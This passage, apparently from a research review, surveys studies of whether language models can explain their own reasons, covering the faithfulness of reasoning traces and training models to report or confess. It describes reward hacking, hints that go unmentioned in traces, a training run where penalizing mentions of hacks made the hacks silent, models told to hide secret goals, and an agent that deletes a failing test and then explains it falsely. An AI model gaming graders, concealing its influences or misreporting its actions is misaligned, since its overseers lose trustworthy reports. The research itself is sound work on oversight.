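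Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped overall, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The NSG varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% across models for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

This could happen without self-knowledge, because any sensible discussion of heart disease might help a predictor. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

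| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Some differences look slightly off because of rounding.)

A model's own explanations were better than substitutes from another model in all five model families, even when the other model was stronger. But the substitutes still provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, although the models that wrote them were explaining their own answers and had not tried to explain the first model's. An outsider can therefore provide most of what makes these explanations useful.

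Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 went straight, explaining that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. A reader who trusted the stated principle would have expected it to go straight again.

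Some wrong guesses were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. But a perfect predictor of Qwen3-32B's usual answers would have scored an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations. The researchers also looked for signs that models were hiding bias. In the income task, misleading explanations were no more common when sex, race or age changed, but they were more common when education or occupation changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts.

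### Explaining odd behaviour

People are more likely to ask for an explanation when a model does something strange. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of such cases for *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using a system called CHIVE. CHIVE runs a model many times on prompts, mostly from real users, and a second model flags unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then makes various edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

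In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The input names caused this kind of mistake, which appeared in 26 of 30 replies but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

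Another case resembles the stocking experiment. Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, the model picked it in 30 of 30 replies and wrote in its reasoning trace that the show had been a big hit. When the show was last, the model picked it in only 4 of 30. An observer who had not rerun the task with the list reordered would probably also have given the show's fame as the reason.

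Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models' own explanations of such behaviour help a predictor who has read the conversation judge whether a particular edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not help any of the five predictors, which ranged from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8.

Karvonen and colleagues also repeated Binder's comparison, using the results of the edits as training data. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on almost 24,000 examples about Qwen and, separately, on the same number about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after the same training. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that another group found a self-advantage with the same two models in a narrower task, with hints planted in the prompts. They suggest that the effect may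 be fragile, or that a model may have to learn its general habits before private information can help, and may need more examples to learn them when the behaviour is so varied.

Karvonen and colleagues found that looking inside Gemma did not help outside observers predict which edits mattered. They gave predictors three tools for reading activations. One answers questions about the activations, another describes them in words, and the third lists the active features. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. The score is the chance of rating a randomly chosen edit that mattered above one that didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro did not improve with the tools either, and two of the tools made Gemini-3.1-Pro worse.

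The tools often revealed what the model was representing without revealing what had caused its behaviour. When an edit did change the behaviour, the verbal descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. In one example, Gemma had to look up the goals of a Twitch streamer whom the user had not named. It copied the name "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and it stopped choosing that name when the default changed. The predictor attributed the choice to fame because the activations suggested famous streamers.

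These tools have worked better in tests where researchers trained an odd habit into a model, because the activations then tend to show something that isn't in the prompt. The CHIVE test also limited the tools to reading activations, since changing them would have been close to running the experiment that the predictor was trying to forecast. Karvonen and colleagues, writing about the use of such tools in Anthropic's safety reports, say the tools can still provide evidence about a model's internal states, but that causal claims based on them are only suggestive.

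### Naming what mattered most

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used a method close to the one that Morris and colleagues used with people choosing homes. They asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on four attributes, such as safety and durability. From a model's earlier choices, the researchers estimated how much weight it gave to each attribute:

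log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄,

where p is the probability of choosing option A, each d is A's lead over B on one attribute, and each β is that attribute's weight. The attribute whose βd most strongly favours the predicted option counts as the main driver of the choice.

This formula predicted 80.4% of new choices, so the models' priorities were fairly stable. But the attribute a model named was the main driver in only 61.0% of cases. Part of the gap came from close calls. In the quarter of cases where the two strongest attributes were closest in strength, the model and the formula disagreed 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where one attribute clearly dominated.

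The formula only estimates what drove a choice, unlike weights that researchers have instilled by training. Freedman and Toni therefore took 314 cases where the formula and the model disagreed about which attribute drove the choice, and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute the formula had picked changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. In these cases, an observer with a simple formula and a record of past choices was a better guide to what drove the choice than the model's own explanation.

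Making a choice also seems to have given the models little advantage in explaining it. In a fresh conversation, Freedman and Toni asked the same model to score how decisive each attribute was, without asking it to choose. The attribute it scored highest was the main driver in 61.3% of cases, almost the same rate as when it explained a choice it had just made.

Models also have trouble identifying what would have changed their predictions. Some of the researchers behind the NSG study had earlier asked seven models to change the details of a case so that their own prediction would flip. For example, a model that rated a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high-risk might answer that a reading of 110 would have changed its rating to low-risk. The models could nearly always name a change that worked, but it was often far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would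 flip the prediction, they usually named one that was too small. They seldom tried to predict their own response to the altered case, and prompting them to do so made almost no difference.

### Why the results differ

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable. Differences between the experiments explain much of the disagreement.

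A model that can still see its reasoning trace when it explains itself has an advantage over observers who can't, but anyone given the trace would share that advantage. In the NSG study, the Gemma models had the smallest advantage over outsiders, at 1.7 points, which must come from something else because these models produced no reasoning traces. Traces may account for some of the other model families' larger advantages, though the families differ in other ways too.

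A model may explain its own answers better than models from other families do simply because it is more like itself. Suppose a doctor believes that age is a major risk factor for heart disease. She will give age a lot of weight in her diagnoses and mention it when she explains them. Her explanations will be fairly accurate even if she remembers nothing about how she reached a particular diagnosis, because the same belief shapes both the diagnosis and the explanation. Mayne and colleagues did not compare models with nearly identical ones, so their results can't show whether a model's advantage comes from this likeness or from access to the process behind a particular answer. Likeness might also explain why, as Barez and colleagues note, tools that translate a model's activations into words usually work better when researchers build them from a copy of that model.

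Observers also had different amounts of information. The outsider in the NSG study, which had seen only the case itself and happened to give the same answer as the model, scored a few points below it. Freedman and Toni's formula drew on 4,800 earlier responses for each type of choice and did better than the model where the two disagreed. In the CHIVE study, an outsider that had learned from thousands of experiments on a model did as well as that model. In one exception, GPT-4o still trailed Llama after thousands of examples, but there the models were predicting what Llama would say rather than what had influenced it.

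The kind of behaviour also matters. A model that assesses hundreds of patients probably weighs the same few facts each time, so a good description of its habits will fit most of its answers. The mistake about randomNum depended on two names in one prompt, which neither knowledge of the model's general habits nor common sense would reveal. The coding agent that deleted a failing test is more like this second case, because its developer wants to know about one unusual action. The evidence so far gives her little reason to trust the agent's explanation more than one from another capable model given the same transcript, though none of these experiments involved a long task.

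## Does reasoning written before an action reveal its cause?

Reasoning written before an action can reveal its cause because it can be part of that cause. Each word of a reasoning trace becomes input to what the model writes next, so the trace can lead to the action. An explanation written afterwards can't have caused it. Suppose the coding agent writes, "Every test has to pass, so I'll delete the one that fails," and then deletes it. If those words led to the deletion, the developer can read the reason in the trace without relying on a later explanation from the agent.

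Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, writes the relationship as

a = f(q, T(q)),

where q is the question, T(q) is the trace that the model writes in response, and a is its answer. The question appears twice because it can affect the answer through the trace or directly. A trace can therefore mislead by leaving out a factor that affected the answer directly, or by arguing for an answer that the model had settled on before it began to write.

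### The hint test

Researchers look for omissions in written reasoning by planting a factor whose effect they can measure. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 by adding biasing features to prompts, such as an authority figure's opinion or a pattern in the positions of the right answers to example questions. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), the models used their written reasoning to rationalize answers that came from these superficial cues.

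In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a version of the test on 12 open models. Young recorded each model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. For example, the hint might be that a Stanford professor favoured option C, or that the model itself had chosen C in an earlier conversation. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it and checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The disclosure rate is the percentage of these traces that did.

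Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) had used the same six types of hint. Young reports that the paper found disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's own study, the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not consistently disclose more. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate. Young's hints were more explicit and the judging was different, so a model's disclosure rate applies only to the version of the test that produced it.

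How the traces are judged matters a great deal. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether each trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. A second method accepted any trace with telltale wording, such as a mention of the professor, and sent the rest to three other models.

| Hint | Disclosure rate, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure rate, keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
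| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from a key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint suggests that many traces mention the professor's opinion but give a different reason for the answer. A developer who searched the traces for "professor" would find these mentions but could still reach the wrong explanation.

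Models may also acknowledge hints more often when the hints look improper. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If so, investigators would be least likely to learn about influences that seemed innocent.

*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT, or "chain of thought", is another name for a reasoning trace) objects that people's explanations leave out influences too. Nobody could list everything that affected a decision. This is a fair defence of traces that omit minor influences, but the hint test counts only cases where the model switched to the answer the hint suggested, and someone who asks why the model chose that answer would want to know about the hint.

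### Cues that arrive through a tool

Agents get much of their information through tools, by opening files or searching emails. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether traces disclose such information as often as they disclose what the user says. They gave 15 open models two-sided questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, together with evidence of which side the user would prefer. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, and was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

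Gema and colleagues checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views. Merely mentioning those views did not count. In all 15 models, the trace recorded this decision more often when the evidence came in the user's message than when a tool returned the same text, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also showed this decision more often for summaries than for raw material.

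To measure how often a preference shapes an answer without acknowledgement, the researchers calculated

U = F(1 − D),

where F is the share of answers that follow the preference and D is the share of those answers whose traces record the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of their traces say so, U is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. U was higher for evidence from tools in every model, by 3 to 21 points.

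Some of these apparent omissions may not be real. Between 43% and 58% of the answers sided with the user in each condition, and an answer can side with the user by coincidence. When that happens, a trace that records no decision to follow the user's preference is correct. Gema and colleagues left out questions on which the model took a firm side without the evidence, but a model that takes a side only on the second run could still agree with the user by coincidence.

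When the researchers told models to name the source of every relevant piece of information, the gap in how openly their traces treated user messages and tools narrowed in seven models. In four of them, this was mainly because the traces became less open about the user's messages. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

The researchers also had GPT-5.6-Luna judge whether an answer had followed the user's preference. When it could read the trace along with the conversation and answer, its score rose by only 0.010 to 0.019 for evidence in the user's message, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For evidence from tools, the trace made no clear difference.

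### Arguing towards a fixed answer

A trace can also mislead when every statement in it is true, if the model would have reached the same answer whatever it wrote. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for this in five small models by training probes on activations from just before the reasoning began. On most tasks, the probes predicted the final answer very accurately.

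The researchers then strengthened the pattern for the opposite answer while the model wrote. This often changed the model's answer, and its reasoning changed to support the new one. In one example, a model had to say whether a sentence about sport was plausible. It normally began with a true statement and answered correctly. With the opposite pattern strengthened, it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and reached the wrong answer. In other cases, the model stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

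Cox and colleagues added the pattern throughout the reasoning, so their experiment shows that the pattern can control the answer, but not that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began. Another of their results suggests that it often wasn't. When they replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers on a task about spotting anachronisms, even though the models leaned strongly toward an answer early on and hardly needed written reasoning for this task. In the one model they tested that was built for long reasoning, adding the pattern rarely changed the answer.

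Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar in models that do reason at length. They studied the decision whether to call a tool, which is closer to what agents do. Probes could predict this decision, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. By altering the activations, the researchers reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The models then often wrote reasoning that rationalized the new decision instead of resisting it. Similarly, when the experimenter's command made PS stand up, he explained that he needed to stretch, although he gave this reason after standing up and the models wrote theirs before acting.

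A hint can make a model's answer depend less on its written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares traces for 100 questions with and without a hint, and counts the steps in each that affect the answer. In 37 cases, the model chose the hinted answer even without the hint, often relying on its written steps to reach it. Adding the hint left the answer the same but sharply reduced the number of steps that affected it, so a reader could not detect the change from the answer.

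Written reasoning sometimes fails to reveal the cause of an answer even without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one film came out before another, and yes again when the films are swapped. Each trace could look sound to someone who read it alone.

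### Penalizing what the trace says

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and a grader scores the result. Models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. If the grader deducts points when the reasoning trace mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the deduction either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. When the grader can't detect the shortcut any other way, training favours the second option because the model keeps the whole reward.

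Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about one of Google's training runs, which put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

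If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 at the end. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while acknowledged hacks would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

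This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. But Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. This supports the conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the mentions to stop.

Penalizing a trace's wording during training encourages the model to write not only what helps it do the task but also what the grader will accept, as a person does when composing a justification. The trace still comes before the action, but that timing no longer makes it a good record of the action's cause.

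Even a trace that is left alone may omit what influenced the model. Young reports that in the 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned those hints in their traces less than 2% of the time.

### When a model needs its written steps

The strongest argument for trusting traces applies to tasks that a model can't do without them. The evaluation group METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that a trace is more like a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan than a story about its reasoning. A model that needs the scratchpad has to put useful information on it.

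Cox and colleagues' results for one model, Gemma 2 9B, fit this well. The last column gives the probes' score for predicting the answer before any reasoning, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Early prediction of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
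| Judging sentences about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

Written reasoning helped most on the logic problems, where the answer was also hardest to predict in advance. The model probably worked out much of the answer as it wrote.

Editing the trace gives similar results. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes. According to Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), these edits sharply reduced accuracy on difficult tests but hardly changed it on easy ones, even when the researchers removed the whole trace. Replacing the reasoning with rows of full stops gave no benefit, so the models needed the trace's content, not just the extra computation.

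Khanzadeh found the same contrast after reversing the logic of a trace's first step. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of scientific ones, but in only 20% of mathematical ones. This evidence is weaker because the audit covered just 30 traces and the model often corrected the planted contradiction. A model that does this is using its trace, even though its answer doesn't change.

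A correct answer to a hard problem doesn't guarantee that the trace shows how the model got there. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained very small models on maths problems paired with worked solutions to other problems. The models still answered 82% of familiar kinds of problem correctly, but never wrote a valid solution. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues found that a trace's influence on an answer and its faithfulness don't always go together. For instance, a hint might lead a model to write a biased argument that produces the answer but doesn't mention the hint.

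The scratchpad argument also applies more to how a model does something than to why. An agent may need pages of reasoning to find a bug in a large program, and those pages are likely to show how it found the bug. But choosing to delete a failing test instead of fixing the code doesn't require that much reasoning, so the agent could make that choice without writing about it. A trace is more likely to reveal a shortcut that takes planning, such as finding where the grader stores the expected answers.

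### The trace and the later account

Traces often contain information that a model's answers leave out. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that when a hint had changed the answer, about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, but nobody had asked the models what influenced them, and there is little reason to explain that when answering a multiple-choice question.

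If someone asks a model to explain an action while its reasoning trace is still in the context, the model can reread the trace, but so can anyone else who has it. The model may also ignore the trace. In one case, researchers planted health concerns in a model's reasoning, which caused it to leave out Coca-Cola, but the model explained the omission by saying that Coca-Cola lacked global influence.

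An agent might write "I'll delete the one that fails" in its reasoning trace and then delete a test. Once software has removed the trace, the agent might instead say that the test was out of date, because that is a common reason for deleting tests. A developer who kept a copy of the trace should give it more weight than the later explanation, since the agent wrote the trace before acting and it may have helped cause the deletion.

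## Can models be trained to report their reasons accurately?

Training can make a model's reports about its reasons more accurate, and some of the improvement carries over to choices the training did not cover. The best evidence concerns stable preferences, such as how much weight a model gives to ceiling height when it chooses homes. There is much less evidence that training gives a model access to the cause of a particular act.

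### Preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini random preferences. They listed 100 characters and assigned each one a kind of choice to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and for each character the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They used these weights to calculate each character's choices, then trained the models on 50 choices per character. The training examples included the options and the choice, but not the weights.

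Suppose that condos had only three attributes, and that Macbeth's weights were −80 for size, 50 for ceiling height and 20 for natural light. If s, h and n are a condo's scores on these attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1, its value to Macbeth is

V = −80s + 50h + 20n.

Condo A scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and condo B scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. Their values are

V(A) = −72 + 30 + 10 = −32

V(B) = −24 + 20 + 4 = 0.

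Macbeth therefore picks B, although A is bigger and has higher ceilings and more light. After training on choices like this, the model chooses between new pairs of condos, and the researchers calculate the weights that best fit its choices. Suppose these are −70, 55 and 15. In a fresh conversation, they ask the model to imagine making such a choice and to state only the weights. If it answers −60, 40 and 30, the correlation with the fitted weights is 0.97. Because most people like space and light, someone relying on common sense might guess 70, 30 and 60, and the correlation would be −0.88.

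The fresh conversation prevents the model from working out its weights by reading its own choices, and because the weights are random, common sense can't help it guess them. However, a model might not learn the random weights perfectly, and any common sense left in its choices could make its reports look more accurate than they should. Plunkett and colleagues therefore put the same questions to the original models, without the training. Those models' answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the trained models were using, while the trained models' own reports had correlations of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

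The researchers then trained the models to report the weights. They gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. They also tested whether training on all 100 characters helped the models report weights that nobody had instilled, using new characters such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal.

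| Weights reported | GPT-4o, before training on reports | GPT-4o, after | GPT-4o-mini, before | GPT-4o-mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights instilled by the researchers | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The model's usual weights in new kinds of choice | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The scores after training are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found among people choosing homes. But the last row of the table is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the row above it, because random weights no longer prevent an outsider from guessing the answer. A model's usual idea of what Jean Valjean would like in a cereal is probably based on common sense, which an outsider might share. Some of the gain could also come from learning to use the scale, for instance by giving price a negative weight rather than a large positive one. All these tests involved comparing options by their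 attributes, so they don't show how accurately models can report their reasons for other kinds of decision.

### Good choices, poor reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family, training them only on choices. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the instilled weights. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were negatively correlated with their behaviour, a result the researchers could not fully explain.

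In a longer study of the largest model, its choices improved well before its reports did. At step 1,000 of training, the weights fitted to its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with the fitted weights. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. A developer who tested only the model's choices at step 1,000 would have found little wrong, but the model's account of those choices would have misled her.

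Atkinson and colleagues think the difference comes from where the network stores the preferences. When they removed the trained changes layer by layer, the later version of the model depended on changes five or six layers earlier. Perhaps a preference has to appear early enough for the remaining layers to put it into words. A test on the 14-billion-parameter model supports this. The model reported its weights poorly after the researchers trained all 40 layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only the later layers did not help.

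The delay does not always occur. In Gemma-4 31B, good reports either developed alongside good choices or never developed. Even in Qwen, the early drop in accuracy largely disappeared when the model could reason in writing before answering.

### True and grounded

An accurate report may not be grounded, in Lindsey's sense of depending on the state it describes. Suppose that training on Macbeth's choices gives a model a tendency to pick small condos and, separately, the belief that Macbeth dislikes large ones. A report based on that belief would be true, but it would stay the same if someone removed the tendency.

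Training can lead a model to report an internal state correctly without that state causing the report. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this "causal bypassing" and compare it to a person who correctly says that she judged a risk by how easily examples came to mind, but says so only because she has read that people generally do this.

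Such a path is hard to rule out. Morris and Plunkett originally thought that only Lindsey's injection experiment had ruled one out, because the pattern for a concept contains nothing about having been injected. A reader objected that a model pushed towards "ocean" might say it detects a thought just because this lets it talk about the ocean. Lindsey then told the model to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could bring up the ocean either way, and the results were similar. Morris and Plunkett still added a note that the experiment might not avoid the problem.

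A report also has to depend on the state it describes. In *Don't Ask* (2026), models rated their own internal states with numbers. Changing the models' activations changed the ratings in the expected direction, but a rating often followed a different state more closely than the one the question was about.

Atkinson and colleagues looked for grounding in the models' weights. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. Both models in a pair had the same training data and chose well, but the one that started from the step-1,000 version of Qwen reported badly, while the one that started from the step-3,000 version reported well. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to its choices and how much to its reports. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 for the good reporters and 0.08 for the bad ones, where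 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

These figures are estimates, so the researchers also ran a direct test. They found the parts of the model that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the model on the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than models that didn't to recover the same share of the training's effect, which is what we would expect if the same parts produce both the choice and the report.

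This method could eventually help investigators assess reports they cannot check, because it does not require them to understand the reports. For now, it can distinguish groups of models but not individual models, because the scores of good and bad reporters overlap. Across 100 characters within a single model, the correlation between similarity and accurate reporting was only 0.197. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", like Bernecker's hypochondriac, who was right about his illness by luck.

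### Explanations that follow changed behaviour

Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, which makes the explanations it is learning from out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether a model then repeats the old explanations. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained it to say how removing the hint would change its answer. The training also penalized it for departing from its original answers, but its behaviour still drifted somewhat.

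For example, the original model might have answered A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. The model was trained to say that removing the hint changes the answer, which is no longer true. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements about people's stories, where the cue was whether the story was told in the first or third person, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request, where the cue was the user's stated role.

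The effect depended on the penalty. Without it, behaviour drifted further, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. When the researchers replaced activations at various points in the network, the effects on the answer and on the explanation correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.527 in the one trained without it.

The model could also explain new behaviour. Guo and colleagues taught it to answer nonsense questions in a particular way, without giving it any explanations of those answers, and it then explained 90.5% of the answers correctly. In another test, they took the explanations from a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of the examples. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

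Guo and colleagues suspect that the training explanations need to agree with the model's current behaviour most of the time. When they controlled this directly, the effect appeared once agreement reached about 70%. But some results with different learning rates did not fit this, so other conditions probably matter too.

These results are more encouraging than those of Karvonen and colleagues, who found no self-advantage after training models on the results of thousands of varied prompt edits. The task may partly explain the difference. Guo and colleagues trained each model on one kind of cue and named the cue in the question, so the model never had to work out which of the many things in a prompt might have mattered.

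### Predicting the effects of changes inside the network

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, trained models to predict the results of experiments on a network. Some questions asked what would happen to the output if the researchers replaced certain activations with those from another prompt, and others asked what would happen if they removed a hint. The table gives the percentage of answers about Qwen3-8B that were exactly right.

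| Question about Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would replacing these activations do? | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| What would removing the hint do? | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers chose the questions so that it actually did so about half the time. Training evidently made a large difference, and Qwen learned to explain its own behavior better than Llama learned to explain Qwen's.

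However, the trained Qwen was explaining a frozen copy of itself from before the training, so it was not strictly explaining its own behaviour. Similarity between models may also account for the advantage. In a third task, models described what patterns in Llama-3.1-8B's activations stood for. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, but its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Singh and colleagues argue that such a self-advantage follows from the design of the networks, because a model already works with its own activation patterns, whereas another model has to learn to translate them.

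The advantage is useful whatever its source, because a model needs far fewer examples to learn to explain itself than to explain another model. Li and colleagues still advise checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Training models to confess

A model may also have the right information and withhold it. OpenAI has tried to address this by training models to write a confession after their main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI rewarded honesty in the confession separately from performance on the task, and the confessions seldom missed misbehaviour. Because the rewards were separate, admitting to a shortcut did not reduce a model's reward for the task. In the training run that Google described, by contrast, the model lost points for mentioning a shortcut.

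Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested a simpler kind of confession training on GPT-4.1. They trained the model on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave it long tasks, with instructions to pursue a particular goal and keep that goal confidential. In one task, the goal was to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more.

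Before the training, the model never admitted to a secret goal when asked directly. Afterwards it nearly always did, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had none. A single score combining missed and false confessions rose from 0 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. Questions with fixed answers worked better than open ones, which led to more denials.

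This is good evidence that training can make a model more willing to disclose what it knows, but not that training gives the model new knowledge of its reasons. The secret goal was in the model's instructions all along, so its earlier denials were closer to lies than to confabulations. The model also confessed to the goal whether or not it had managed to carry it out.

Other researchers have trained models to describe habits that don't appear in the prompt. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known habits in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small add-on that made all the copies describe their habits. They used it on 56 new models that other researchers had trained to hide a troubling habit. An AI investigator using the add-on identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

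In a separate test, one model had learned 52 ways of exploiting the program that scored its answers. It reported 16 of these with the add-on and 2 without it, but never reported the aim that connected them, which was to get a high score. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) found that when the add-on missed a habit, it consistently reported a wrong one instead. The paper's own version of the add-on roughly halved the rate of these false reports. Training a model to describe itself can therefore produce new confabulations as well as true reports.

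### One fact about Macbeth

Macbeth's weights are the same in every choice, so a model could report them correctly by recalling one fact about him. If the model once picked a large condo for Macbeth because the listing mentioned Scotland, it might still explain that choice by giving its usual weights, which would describe its choices in general but not this one. Singh and colleagues call the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but stress that it tests stable traits and not the computation behind a single output. Plunkett and colleagues agree that they did not test whether the models were introspecting, and that training on choices might have taught the models to give accurate reports without introspection.

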